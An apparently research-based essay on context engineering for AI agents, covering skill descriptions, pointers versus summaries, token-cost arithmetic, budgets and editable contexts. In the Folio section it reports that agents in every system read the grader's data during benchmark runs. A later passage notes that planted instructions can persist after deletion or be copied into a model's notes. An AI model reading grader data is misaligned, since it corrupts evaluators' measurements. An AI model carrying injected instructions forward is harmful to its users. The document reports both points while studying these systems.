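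According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation, the first stage takes about 100 tokens per skill and the second takes under 5,000. Bundled files use no tokens until the agent reads them, and the agent can run a script without reading it. A description is limited to 1,024 characters and must say both what the skill does and when to use it. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) applies the same rule to the topics within a skill. It gives an agent that operates desktop software an index of topics, each with one sentence on when to use it, and loads a topic's text and pictures only when the agent picks it.

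In the recall example, the worker could read forty descriptions (600 tokens), the outlines of the twelve reports that mention a seal (300 tokens), and the parts lists of those twelve (1,200 tokens). That is 2,100 tokens instead of 40,000.

Anthropic now loads more than skills in stages. According to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code keeps the full definitions of some tools out of the context until the agent searches for them, and its code review instructions have moved from the system prompt (the standing instructions a model always sees) into a skill. For its newest models, Anthropic cut over 80% of that prompt without measurable loss on its own coding tests. Part of the cut came from deleting rules those models no longer needed, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of staged loading alone.

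### How much depends on the description

The agent can also stop too early at any stage. *mimeo* (2026) turned the public writings of well-known AI researchers into skills and let agents decide whether to open them. The agents did so in 5 of 16 runs, and never opened the skill based on Richard Sutton. Its description was accurate, but Sutton's research agenda doesn't look relevant to someone reviewing code. The agents scored about as well as those that always had the skill in context, so leaving it closed did no visible harm in this case.

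*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) counted how often an agent loaded different skills without being told to. On one benchmark, the agent never loaded either of two skills that shared a description, in 75 episodes each. On another, it loaded those two in 21 and 37 of 120 episodes, and two skills produced by a different method in 67 and 79. The paper concludes that the description largely decides whether the agent loads a skill. The methods that produced the rarely loaded skills had improved the instructions but kept the original description, so the agent often didn't read the improved instructions.

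Better wording alone can make an option more likely to be chosen. Wang and colleagues made controlled changes to the descriptions of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside programs. Errors about what a tool is for had the largest effect on selection (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%). Among servers that did the same job, one with a description that met the researchers' standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Likewise, two reports with the same facts can have very different chances of being read, depending on how they are described.

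In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of labels with full text. They gave search models 75 tasks and a pool of about 80,000 skills, and measured how often the top-ranked skill was one the task needed. The strongest untrained system succeeded on 68.0% of tasks when it could read the skills' full text and on 24.0% when it saw only their names and descriptions. Longer descriptions didn't close the gap. One search model found the right skill from its label 26.9% of the time when the description had at most 19 words, and 20.5% when it had more than 35.

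Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-5.4-mini read each needed skill in full and write a new description of 40 to 60 words, without seeing the task. With these descriptions, the three systems they compared were right for 53% to 61% of tasks, up from 24% to 27% with the original descriptions. With the full text of the skills, they were right for 64% to 74%. The results for the new descriptions probably overstate how well such descriptions work, because only the needed skills got them and the rest of the pool kept the original ones.

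The data-processing argument predicts the remaining gap for any text written before the question is known. A reader can still open the source, but will do so only if the label suggests it is worth opening.

### What long lists of labels cost

Longer labels take up space in every context that holds them. The forty summaries in the table come to only 1,400 tokens, but a model reads its whole context again on every turn. Over 50 turns, it reads 70,000 tokens of summaries, compared with 20,000 for titles.

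In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight models 82 tasks, each with the skills it needed and up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Adding 10 irrelevant skills did not raise the number of tokens read per run, but adding 100 raised it by 28%, and adding 1,000 raised it from 485,000 to 1.95 million. Anthropic's claim in its documentation that an agent can have many skills without a context penalty therefore held with 10 irrelevant skills, but not with 100 or 1,000.

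The agents also loaded fewer of the needed skills when many others were installed. They loaded 73.6% with no others installed and 27.4% with 1,000 others. In 51.6% of the runs with 1,000 others, they loaded no skill at all. They seldom loaded a wrong skill instead.

Length was not the main cause. When Liu and colleagues kept all 1,000 entries on ten of the tasks but replaced their text with placeholders of about the same length, the share of needed skills loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Hiding only the descriptions had almost the same effect (63.3%), though that test had a single run per task and model. The earlier study of filler text found a similar pattern for reading, with competing statements doing far more damage than neutral ones.

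The second cause was having to choose skills while working. When the same models only had to pick skills from the full list of 1,000, they found 73.9% of the needed ones. This suggests giving the labels to one worker that only chooses, and passing only the chosen pointers to the worker that does the task. With 100 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of needed skills loaded from 53.3% to 73.0% and the success rate from 49.4% to 54.9%. The drawback is that the second worker can't open a skill the chooser left out. Each task needed 2.52 skills on average, and with 1,000 irrelevant skills the chooser passed along 1.78 of the needed ones.

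In other experiments, agents opened too much. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), most open-weight models loaded skills at similar rates whether or not a relevant one was on the list.

The forty reports are a hard case because they resemble each other. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) matched tasks to skill descriptions with a small search model. Its first choice was right 97.7% of the time when the pool had 5 random skills and 84.1% when it had 100. When the other skills were similar to the right one, accuracy was 70.5% with 5 skills and 53.4% with 100, so choosing among 5 similar skills was harder than choosing among 100 random ones.

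An agent can also hide the problem by succeeding without the material it failed to open. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 loaded from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A capable model can often work out a procedure for itself, but not a specific fact such as a batch number, so a test of pointers has to count the needed pointers the agent didn't open as well as its correct answers.

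### Folio: folding old context into an outline

*Folio* (Ruan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an outline method for a single agent on a long task. It writes labels while the agent works, so they are ready before the context needs compacting, whereas other systems have a model summarise the context once it is full.

One system keeps three levels of record. The lowest is a log of everything the agent received. At the middle level, a program writes one row for each tool call, giving the tool, the purpose the agent gave, and the size and first line of the result. For large results, the row also shows the structure, such as a list of 135 items that each have an id and a name. The top level is a short note of outcomes and facts, which the model adds to its reply at the end of each turn (one user message and all the work that follows it). Each call has the same handle at every level, such as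 t3.12 for the twelfth call of the third turn.

When Folio folds the context, it replaces the old material with an outline made from these records. The latest finished turn keeps its note and its rows, the two before it keep only their notes, and older turns keep only a shortened goal and an outcome. In the main set-up, about 10,000 tokens go to the outline and 40,000 to original results from the turn in progress, mostly recent ones. A turn's description never gets fuller in a later fold. This rule keeps the start of the prompt from changing, and providers charge much less for a start that matches a recent request.

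Folio decides when to fold by comparing costs. After a fold, the context has a size of about

*S* = *B* + *L* + *D*,

where *B* is the fixed beginning (instructions and tool definitions), *L* is the 50,000 tokens for the outline and original results, and *D* is a list of saved findings. On every request, Folio adds up the cached tokens that the agent reads beyond *S*. It folds when the total reaches the price of rewriting *L* + *D*, and at the prices in the experiment an ordinary input token cost as much as 30 cached ones. With *D* at 1,200 tokens, the threshold is 30 × 51,200, or about 1.5 million cached tokens. An agent whose context is 100,000 tokens larger than *S* would reach it after 16 requests.

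The agent retrieves folded material with two tools, scan and ctx, which both take the handles in the outline. Scan can list the calls in a turn, read up to 200 lines of a result, or search everything folded and return one line per match with its handle. Ctx puts the full text of one or more results in a file, runs a command on it and returns only the output. If t3.12 is a 900-row table, the agent can look up one row with scan and count all the rows with ctx. It can then save the finding, with its handle, in a store called the dossier, which Folio copies into the context after every fold.

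Suppose the agent in the recall example read the forty reports as calls t3.1 to t3.40, and Folio has since folded them. When the recall arrives, one ctx command can search all forty for "4471" and return three lines.

Ruan and colleagues tested Folio on 75 tasks in five long sessions, running every system on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Folio solved 66 tasks, the same agent program with model-written summaries solved 54, Claude Code solved 59 and Codex solved 57. Folio's lead over the version with summaries is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.004), but its leads over Claude Code (*p* = 0.19) and Codex (*p* = 0.06) could be. Much of Folio's lead came from two of the 15 kinds of task. The benchmark also flagged some runs of every system for reading the grader's data, but the researchers still counted them. It flagged 8 runs for Folio and between 9 and 27 for each of the other systems with the same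 context window.

The version with summaries cost 2.4 times as much as Folio. Some of Folio's saving comes from acting earlier, since it typically folded at 242,000 tokens, while the other version waited until about 908,000 to summarise. Folio's speed advantage is clearer. A fold took a median of 0.6 seconds, because no model had to write anything, compared with 101 seconds for a summary.

Ruan and colleagues removed the parts one after another on one session of 15 tasks to see which mattered. Costs are in millions of tokens per task, converted by price to the equivalent number of cached tokens.

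| Version | Tasks solved | Folds | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Folio | 13 | 16 | 18.1 |
| Without the dossier | 13 | 18 | 20.9 |
| Also without scan and ctx | 8 | 18 | 18.7 |
| Also without the outline | 11 | 31 | 29.4 |

In the third version, the agent could not open the handles in its outline, so it had little more than a summary, and it solved five fewer tasks. But three of its seven failures were timeouts or agent errors, and the number solved varied by three or four between sessions anyway. The evidence for the outline's effect on cost is stronger. Without the outline, the context held only raw results and refilled quickly, so Folio folded almost twice as often.

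Removing the model's notes lowered the score on all 75 tasks from 66 to 63, which is also within the normal variation. The rows the program writes may therefore provide most of the labelling, and they take no extra model calls. This may not hold for prose. A row with the tool, the size and the first line describes a table of courses well, but would leave out the seal in report 29.

Ruan and colleagues also varied the space left after a fold, using one session. As it grew from 10,000 to 70,000 tokens, the number of times the agent went back for folded material fell from 144 to 12. The cost was lowest at 30,000 tokens. With less space the agent kept reopening folded material, and with more it carried text it didn't use. All of these results come from one benchmark and one model.

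### Searching the content itself

In one of Folio's runs, the agent had to build an exam schedule from 793 kilobytes of course announcements that were no longer in its context. It ran one command over the whole range of calls and got back 6,400 tokens of exam details. The command covered all the announcements, so the agent didn't have to pick the right ones by their labels.

Search makes up for much of what a label leaves out, because it runs after the question is known. A matching line such as "fitted seal, lot 4471", returned with a handle, serves as a label specific to that question. Claude Code finds files this way, by searching for patterns in their names or words in their text. Anthropic notes that this avoids relying on an out-of-date index but takes longer than fetching material prepared in advance.

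A text search can miss relevant material that is worded differently. The root model's search for "B-4471" would miss "lot 4471". Shortening the search to "4471" would catch that, but it would still miss an engineer's note saying "same seals as station 17" or an attached photograph of the delivery note.

Some search systems instead compare meanings, using an embedding model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. On the 80,000 skills, Zheng and colleagues found that a standard word search ranked a needed skill first for 31.4% of tasks, while the embedding models in their main comparison did so for 56.0% to 64.0% before any special training. Those tasks were requests in ordinary language. Word search may well be better for a batch number, since an embedding model with no information about B-4471 or B-4417 would give them similar lists.

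A "full text" search can also miss the end of a document. The embedding models that Zheng and colleagues trained read at most the first 2,500 characters of a skill's instructions. A report of 1,000 tokens is usually longer than that, so these models would miss a parts list on its last page. *Beyond Task-Only Matching* (2026) instead cuts each skill into overlapping passages and searches those, because conditions such as required inputs and exceptions often appear in a skill's body but not in its description.

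Several searches together find more than a single search does. Liu and colleagues had a model write a few different queries for each task and pooled the results. With 10,000 irrelevant skills in the search pool, the combined results included everything the task needed in 86.2% of cases, against 78.0% for a single query. For the seal recall, the queries might be "4471", "recalled seal" and "same batch".

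That still leaves something missing in about one case in seven, so search works best together with labels. Twelve of the forty descriptions mention a seal, and a search for "4471" matches three of those reports. The worker can use about 900 tokens to open the parts lists of the other nine and check whether any of those engineers described the batch in other words.

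## Counting and limiting the cost of opening pointers

Labels and searches help a worker choose which reports to open. The number of input tokens then depends on how the worker opens them, because every call to a language model sends the whole context again.

### One at a time, in a batch, or everything at once

Suppose a worker has *B* tokens of instructions and opens *m* items of *s* tokens each, one per call. Its first call reads *B* tokens and ends with a request for an item. The next call reads *B* + *s*, the one after that *B* + 2*s*, and the last, which produces the answer, reads *B* + *ms*. Together the *m* + 1 calls read

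(*m* + 1)*B* + *s* · *m*(*m* + 1)/2

tokens. If the sender copies all *M* items into the context at the start, a single call reads *B* + *Ms*.

In the recall example, *B* is 2,000, *s* is 1,000 and *M* is 40, so copying everything uses 42,000 tokens. Opening the three reports that matter uses 14,000 and opening six uses 35,000, but opening seven uses 44,000, which is more than copying everything. By the time the worker answers, it has read the first of those seven reports seven times.

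A worker that knows which reports it wants can request them all together. This takes two calls and 2*B* + *ms* tokens, which is fewer tokens than opening them one at a time if there is more than one, and fewer than copying everything if *m* is below 38. The table compares the two ways of opening reports. Its last column accounts for a discount on re-read tokens, explained below.

| Reports opened | One batch | One at a time | One at a time, re-read tokens at a tenth of the price |
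|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,000 | 14,000 | 5,900 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 35,000 | 10,700 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 44,000 | 12,500 |
| 19 | 23,000 | 230,000 | 41,900 |
| 20 | 24,000 | 252,000 | 45,000 |
| 38 | 42,000 | 819,000 | 117,900 |

Opening reports one at a time compares worse with copying as the collection grows. Its cost rises with the square of the number opened, *m*, so the break-even point rises only with the square root of the collection size, *M*. The worker can open 6 of 40 reports (15%) before copying costs less, but only 25 of 400 (about 6%).

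The labels, forty one-line descriptions, also take up space in every call and raise *B* to 2,600. Opening six reports then takes 39,200 tokens, still slightly fewer than copying.

Batching has a drawback too, since the worker has to choose every report before reading any. An engineer's note that says "same seals as station 17" is useful only if the worker can still open report 17. A sensible compromise is to open the likely reports in one batch and any reports they refer to in a second.

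### What the price lists change

Providers charge much less for the start of a prompt when it matches a recent request, because they cache the results of processing it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists these cached tokens at a tenth of the input price on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI charges a tenth for all three of its GPT-6 models.

If a re-read token costs a fraction *r* of a new one, opening items one at a time costs

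*B* + *ms* + *r*(*mB* + *s* · *m*(*m* − 1)/2).

When re-read text is billed at a tenth of the price, the worker can open 19 reports instead of 6 before copying is cheaper. The discount hardly affects batches, because they re-read only the instructions.

However, the formula omits the charge for storing text in the cache, which is 1.25 times the input price at both companies. The single call that copies everything can avoid this charge because its context is not read again. The table shows the largest number of reports a worker can open one at a time for less than the cost of copying all forty.

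| Price of a re-read token | Without the storage charge | With the storage charge |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 6 | does not apply |
| A tenth (most Claude models, GPT-6) | 19 | 17 |
| A twentieth (Claude Opus 5.5) | 23 | 21 |
| A fortieth (Claude Fable 5.1) | 28 | 24 |

Output tokens are also missing, and they cost five times as much as input tokens on both companies' current models. A worker that writes 100 tokens of reasoning and commands before opening a pointer adds the equivalent of 500 input tokens each time, and then re-reads what it wrote. With re-reading billed at a tenth of the input price and the storage charge included, this lowers the break-even from 17 reports to 14.

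A long wait can also undo the discount. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. If a worker opens a pointer and waits ten minutes for someone to produce the content, its next call is charged the storage price for the whole context again. A one-hour cache avoids that but costs twice the input price to fill. Opening pointers one at a time also adds waiting, because each opening must finish before the next begins. Nineteen openings take twenty calls in a row, while opening all nineteen in a batch takes two.

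Very long prompts make pointers more attractive on some models. OpenAI charges a higher rate for long prompts to GPT-6 Astra, including for re-read text, and that rate starts when a prompt contains the instructions and about 270 reports. Anthropic's per-token rate for its recent models stays the same up to a million tokens.

### Helpers read more in total and less each

A worker can also leave every report closed and give each to a fresh helper that replies in 50 tokens. The forty helpers each read the instructions and one report, which comes to 120,000 tokens in all. The worker reads its instructions once before starting the helpers and again with their forty replies, which adds 6,000. The total of 126,000 is three times as many tokens as copying everything would use, but no worker holds more than 4,000 at once.

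The discount on re-read text helps here only if all the contexts begin with identical instructions, the helpers run on the same model, and they start after the first call has filled the cache. The helpers then re-read the 2,000 tokens of instructions at the discounted rate, and the total falls to the equivalent of about 52,000 new tokens. The helpers don't need each other's replies, so they can run at the same time or, if the work isn't urgent, through Anthropic's batch service at half price.

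When a worker needs only one fact from a report, whether it is cheaper to open the report or ask a helper depends on how many more calls the worker will make. If it opens the report, it carries 1,000 extra tokens through every later call. If it asks a helper, it pays for 2,000 tokens of instructions but carries only the 50-token reply. When re-reading is billed at full price, the helper is cheaper if the worker will make at least 3 more calls after the one that takes in the result. When re-reading is billed at a tenth of that price, the minimum is 22 calls, or 3 if the helper's instructions are also cached. These figures leave out the helper's output.

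### When opening is worth it

Opening a report is worth the cost if

*p* · *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that its content will change the worker's answer, *V* is how much the better answer is worth, and *c* is the cost of opening it. That cost is about *s*(1 + *rn*) + *rC*. Here *C* is the size of the context before the opening, which the extra call has to re-read, and *n* is the number of calls in which the worker will carry the report after first reading it.

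Suppose a worker with 2,000 tokens in its context opens a report and then makes five more calls. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, that costs as much as 1,700 new tokens, or 1.7 cents. If an overlooked seal would cause $5,000 of damage, the worker should open any report with more than about one chance in 300,000 of mentioning the batch. Even report 29, titled "annual service", is much more likely than that to mention it.

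Under the rule, all forty maintenance reports should be read. Copying them costs 42 cents and forty helpers cost $1.26 at full price, so pointers save little money here, and the reason to use them is to keep each context short. Cost matters more at scale, since a million reports at 1.7 cents each would cost $17,000 on Astra, or $170 on GPT-6 Luna, which costs a hundredth as much.

In the rule, *p* is the probability that opening a report will change the answer, and a relevant report may not change it. If the question is only whether any station fitted a seal from the batch, a worker should stop once it has found one. The other 39 reports cannot change the answer, even if two of them also mention the batch. If the question asks for every such station, *p* remains above zero until someone has read the last report.

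The worker has to estimate *p* from a label, and the experiments with skills showed that agents often leave useful material closed. When *V* is high, errors in that estimate matter less, because even a badly underestimated *p* can still justify opening a pointer that takes up little context. The notes to Ought's Patchwork mention the same idea as future work, in the form of budgets that depend on the value of the information.

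### A budget that each worker divides

A rule for opening a single pointer does not limit the total number of openings, because every worker can start others. Christiano's meta-execution limits the total by counting operations. The system gives the first agent a budget, for example a billion operations, and an agent uses one each time it looks at an object or sends a message. An agent that sends a message must also give the recipient part of its remaining budget, and the recipient returns whatever it does not use. An agent whose budget runs out must reply at once, though its reply can be an error message that explains the overrun and asks for more.

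In the recall example, the reports form a list. Each worker uses three operations to open the list, ask a helper about the first report, and pass the rest to another worker. The helper uses two more to open the report and the batch number. Forty reports therefore take 200 operations, and the last worker uses one more to find that the list is empty.

With only 100 operations, the workers read twenty reports and find stations 3 and 17. The twenty-first worker has no operations left and must reply immediately. If it returns "out of budget, reports 21 to 40 not read" and every worker above it passes that on, the user knows the list is incomplete. If any of them drops the warning, the user gets a list that appears complete but omits station 29.

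How workers divide a budget can matter more than its size. Suppose the first worker has 1,000 operations, and each worker starts both its helpers at the same time and gives each half of what remains. The budgets shrink to 498, 247, 122, 59, 28, 12 and 4, and the workers read about seven reports before running out. Each helper returns most of its share, but too late for the workers further down the list. If each worker instead waits for the report helper's reply before starting the other helper, it can pass on all the leftover operations, and a starting budget of 201 is enough. Returning unused budget therefore helps only when workers start their helpers one at a time, which takes longer.

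Ought adopted nearly the same arrangement for its workspaces, in which a worker limits how much a sub-question may use and then deducts what it used. For workspaces that people return to and improve, Ought guessed that a sub-question should start with a small share. Its parent can increase that share later, which sends the workspace back for another look. This suits uncertain questions, since a parent can use a small amount to find out whether one is promising.

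The number of operations is a crude measure of what a language model costs to run. Opening a batch number and opening a 1,000-token report each count as one operation, although the report costs hundreds of times more to read. Ought's Mosaic limited time and characters instead. For model calls, a budget in tokens or dollars tracks spending more closely. It would also stop the rare runaway runs that made the costs of Zhang and colleagues' recursive method so uneven.

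A budget also guarantees that the work ends. Patchwork had none, and because it could repeat recorded steps without a person, it could in principle loop forever. Ought added a check to prevent this and noted that the check would be unnecessary with a budget that shrinks at every step.

### Answers that nobody has computed yet

A pointer can lead to existing text, or it can stand for the answer to a question that nobody has worked on yet. Patchwork gives a worker this second kind of pointer as soon as she asks a sub-question. She can pass it on before the answer exists, and she waits for the answer only if she opens the pointer.

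For example, a worker asks which stations fitted the recalled batch and receives the unopened answer #3. She asks which of the stations in #3 have a spare pump and receives #4, then asks for a work schedule for the stations in #4 and receives #5. She has asked three dependent questions without waiting for any answers. When she opens #5, the system delays her next step until all the necessary answers are ready.

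Ought works lazily because this may reduce human effort, since nobody has to answer a question whose result turns out not to matter, or answer one in more detail than its reader needs. If the manufacturer withdraws the recall before anyone opens #5, nobody will have read a report. The drawback is that whoever does open #5 waits longer, because the three pieces of work start only then and have to run one after another. An eager system would have started the first as soon as the worker asked.

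Ought suggested recovering some of that time by guessing replies before they arrive. If replies to some question usually have the form "The answer is #1", the system can continue as if this one will too, and redo the later steps if it does not. Processors do the same when they predict which way a program will branch.

Lazy evaluation also delays the discovery that a question can't be answered, and the worker who discovers it may not be the one who asked. In Ought's example, a worker receives "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" A lazy store therefore needs a way to mark an answer as failed, which Patchwork lacked.

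Deferred work also raises the question of whose budget it should count against. In Christiano's scheme, the operations come out of the asker's budget when she sends the message, and the reply comes straight back. With a lazy answer, the asker may have finished her own work long before anyone opens the pointer. If she reserved operations for it, they stay unavailable when nobody opens it, and any left over can't go back to her once she has finished. If the operations come out of the budget of the worker who opens the pointer, a worker with five operations may open what looks like a short answer and set off 201 operations of reading.

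Patchwork evaluated lazily but had no budgets, so it never had to settle whose budget covers the work of opening a pointer. The safest arrangement is probably for the asker to state a limit in the pointer's label and for the opener's budget to cover the work up to that limit. The opener then knows the worst case before opening the pointer, as a worker knows a report's size when the label gives it.

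The store should save the result, whoever the tokens are counted against. Suppose four workers each open #3, and producing it takes the forty helpers and 126,000 tokens. Without saving, the system does the work four times and reads 504,000 tokens. With saving, the first opening triggers the work and the other three workers read a short list. Patchwork's store records which answers are in progress and which workers are waiting for them, so a worker who opens #3 halfway through waits for the result instead of starting the work again. The store also keeps only one copy of identical data.

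Saving the result is safe because messages never change, but if the helpers missed a station, all four workers receive the same mistake. Four separate runs might have produced different lists, and the disagreement would have signaled a possible error, but that is a lot of computation to check one answer.

### One answer for everything behind a pointer

Leaving a pointer closed also helps when the system records workers' actions. Patchwork treats a person as always taking the same action when shown the same page, so when a page comes up again, the system repeats the recorded action instead of asking another worker. A page that shows only "#1" looks the same whatever #1 contains, so an action taken before opening #1 can apply to any content.

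Ought illustrates this with the task of finding a list's length. A worker sees "What is the length of list #1?" and asks whether #1 is empty. If the reply is "Yes", she returns 0. If it is "No", she asks for the remainder of the list, which arrives as #2, then for the length of #2, which arrives as #3, and then for 1 + #3, and she returns that result without opening it. These two cases give the high-level structure of the algorithm, and the same recorded actions work for a list of three elements or three million. A person or a recorded action still has to answer small questions, such as whether a given list is empty.

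Most of the coordination in the recall example can be automated in the same way. Each worker in the chain takes up to five steps: opening the list, asking about its first report, asking about the rest, opening the first reply, and answering. The answer takes one form when the reply is "Yes", another when it is "No", and a third when the list is empty, which makes seven decisions in total. Once people have made all seven, the system can handle the chain for forty thousand reports without further help. Each report still needs a reader, because a helper who opens one sees text that nobody has seen before.

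The lambda-calculus test of Affable took this furthest. According to Ought, Derek Elkins followed a standard design called the CEK machine, named after the three things it keeps track of: the expression it is working on (control), the current values of the variables (environment) and what to do next (continuation). These are the two expressions that he worked through by hand:

- (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies a function that returns its input to another function of the same kind.
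- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which applies a function that takes two inputs and returns the first.

The second expression makes the machine look past the latest variable, *y*, to find the value of *x*. Together, the two expressions used every rule the machine has, so the recorded actions were enough even for exponentiation with numbers written as functions and for expressions that loop forever. The whole language needs so few recorded steps because each step handles its subexpressions through closed pointers. Questions in ordinary language vary much more in wording, and two pages that differ by a single word count as different.

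Budgets interfere with this reuse. If a workspace shows how many operations remain, the forty-one workers in the recall chain see 201, 196, 191 and so on, and no two pages match. Christiano avoided this in some of his programs by showing the budget rounded to the nearest power of ten. The workers would then start with only three figures (100, 10 and 1), so recorded actions would apply to most of them, although a worker could no longer tell 60 operations from 201. Two other options in Patchwork's notes are to hide the budget behind a pointer that workers can ask about when they need to, or to replace exact matching with a system that predicts what a worker would do on a similar page.

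Replaying recorded actions repeats bad decisions as reliably as good ones. If the first person to see a "No" reply forgets to pass on the results for the rest of the list, the system will omit them every time.

### Closing a pointer after use

Opened material would take up much less of a worker's own context over time if the worker could remove it afterwards. In most systems it can't, so whatever it opens stays until compaction. The printed output that the root model sees in the recursive method also stays until compaction.

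In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its own context. They keep a copy of the context in a file and tell the model the file's path. The model can change the file with ordinary commands, and its next call reads the changed version. If the model makes no edits, its new text is added at the end as usual.

If the worker replaces each report with a 50-token note when it opens the next, opening seven reports uses about 24,000 tokens instead of 44,000. The worker can open up to twelve reports, instead of six, and still use fewer tokens than copying everything. Opening all forty uses 161,000 tokens instead of 902,000, and the context never exceeds 4,950 tokens. These figures assume full price for re-reading and exclude the output tokens for writing the notes.

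The models in the study sometimes left a pointer in place of text they removed from their context. In one research run, the model wrote a loop that replaced long retrieved documents with only their document numbers, which any later call could use to fetch the text again. Other edits left only a summary, so details it omitted might be lost. Adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to make the model back up its context before condensing it.

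The earlier the closed material sits in the context, the more computation the next call takes, because a cache can reuse only what comes before the first change. Shao and colleagues calculate the difference for Qwen3.6-27B with a 20,000-token context and a 500-token reply. A call that only adds text at the end can reuse 18,000 tokens and takes 1.41 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. A call after an edit in the middle takes about four times as many, and one after an edit at the start takes 7.7 times as many.

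At Anthropic's usual prices, removing a 1,000-token report that has 10,000 tokens after it costs the equivalent of 11,500 new tokens, because the provider has to process and store everything after the edit again. Replacing the report with a 50-token note saves the equivalent of 95 new tokens per call, so the edit pays for itself after about 120 more calls. Closing a report right after reading it adds almost no cost. It is better to wait and close old reports together, unless they are confusing the model or the context window is nearly full.

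Shao and colleagues measured compute this way, counting the operations a server would perform with an ordinary cache. On BrowseComp-Plus, with Qwen3.6-27B and a context limit of about 32,000 tokens, their method scored 59.4%, about 6 percentage points (11.4% in relative terms) above the next-best method, and used 21.5% less compute. The next-best method summarised the context when it filled up, in the style of OpenAI's Codex.

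On ten software tasks lasting up to 12 hours, the method scored 44.6, compared with 42.3 for summaries, and used 59% less compute. On the TerminalBench 2.1 coding tests, it matched the accuracy of summaries with about 30% less compute.

The small limit means these tests favour any method that keeps a context short, since many current models have windows thirty times as large. One test with 272,000-token contexts suggests that the advantage isn't confined to small windows. Six agents running GPT-5.6 Sol worked on connected software projects for more than 24 hours. For the same spending, their speed-up was 65% greater with editable contexts than with summaries.

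Smaller models may also lack the skill to edit their own context well. Qwen3.5-9B scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus with editable context and 34.7% with summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two methods scored about the same (42.5% and 42.1%), and the editing version used 39% less compute.

The researchers also changed the server to reduce the computation an edit wastes. Their method, Suffix Cache Reuse, keeps the stored results for the unchanged text that follows an edit and moves them to their new position. On BrowseComp-Plus, it cut server compute by another 35% at about the same accuracy. But roughly two thirds of the extra text it reused was unrelated to closing pointers. The server would otherwise have had to reprocess that text because chat systems remove a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The change also requires control of the server, so customers of a commercial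 model can't make it themselves.

Reusing results can weaken the protection that some people rely on pointers to provide. The reused results were computed while the removed text was still in the context, and Shao and colleagues note that these results can retain information from that text. A planted instruction may therefore continue to influence later text after the model deletes it. The researchers also warn that when the context is editable, the model may copy such instructions into its own notes, which gives them a new way to persist.

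### Sharing the start of the context

When several workers need the same background, placing it in identical form at the start of each context can cut its cost. *Context as a Resource*, a preprint by Tian, Hu and Du dated November 2026, describes ClonAct, a personal assistant built around this idea. A user gives the assistant several tasks at once, and each runs in its own context. Every context begins with the same block of instructions, workspace conventions, the full tool list and a few verified facts.

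The block has to match exactly, so the system never edits it for a single task. If a task may only read files, its prompt still lists every tool, and the program that runs the tools rejects any attempt to write. Updates to the block wait until no task is running. If some task is always running, new tasks start with the new version while those in progress finish with the old one, as with immutable messages.

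ClonAct also avoids handing off tasks as summaries, because the context that discussed a task with the user then carries it out. A small classifier assigns each incoming message to a context. The competing design instead uses a language model as a router, which reads every message and writes a task description for a separate worker.

In 150 test episodes with a DeepSeek model, ClonAct read 45.9% fewer prompt tokens than the router design and cost 38.9% less ($6.92 against $11.33). It passed 74.7% of the episodes and the router design passed 72.0%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.60). A single session that handled everything in one context used fewer tokens than ClonAct (2.44 million an episode against 3.45 million) but passed only 66.0% of the episodes. It also took 28.3 seconds to answer a user who asked how a running task was going, compared with 7.3 seconds for ClonAct.

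The savings can't be credited to the shared block alone, because ClonAct also removes the router. Providers billed 97.9% of its workers' prompt tokens at the re-read rate, but most workers make many calls and also re-read their own earlier text. Tian and colleagues note that the billing data do not establish whether separate contexts shared stored results.

Reading fewer tokens did not always lower the cost. When requests arrived quickly, ClonAct read 45.1% fewer tokens than the router design but cost slightly more, at $0.545 per stream of requests against $0.528. The router re-read a long history, 98.2% of it from the cache at $0.003 per million tokens. ClonAct's classifier read little, but none of it came from the cache, and at $0.042 per million tokens this reading added $0.118 to each stream. When requests arrived more slowly, ClonAct was 24.6% cheaper than the router design.

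Cheap re-reading can even make copying beat pointers. Suppose forty workers have forty different questions about the maintenance reports, and each needs three reports. If all forty contexts begin with the instructions and every report, the first worker pays for 42,000 tokens and the rest re-read them. If each worker begins with only the instructions and opens its three reports one at a time, the cache helps much less, because the workers open different reports. Without the storage charge, and with output left out, the totals in equivalent new tokens are:

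| Price of a re-read token | Shared copy of all forty reports | Shared instructions, three reports opened each |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 206,000 | 166,000 |
| A fortieth (Claude Fable 5.1) | 83,000 | 133,000 |

On Claude Fable 5.1, the shared copy costs about 38% less. It works only while the reports fit in the context window and the questions arrive before the cache expires, and it gives each worker 37 reports the worker doesn't need.

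## Testing what gets lost and finding the cause

Counting tokens shows which method of passing material uses the fewest, but not whether the answers are still complete. The handoff experiments described earlier each compare only some of the methods. Anyone with a set of documents and a model can compare all the methods by planting known facts in the documents and counting how many reach the final answer.

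### Four arms

The test gives one model the same tasks and the same token limit under four conditions, or arms. For the recall example, they are:

- In the copy arm, the worker gets the full text of all forty reports.
- In the summary arm, the worker gets forty summaries and cannot reach the originals.
- In the labelled arm, the worker gets forty pointers, each with a one-line description, and a command that opens them.
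- In the unlabelled arm, the worker gets the same command and forty bare numbers.

The prompt in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* already suits the labelled arm. It lists numbered items, each with a short description. The model writes a load command with an item's number, and the system adds that item's full text, for up to ten rounds. Deleting the descriptions makes the prompt suit the unlabelled arm.

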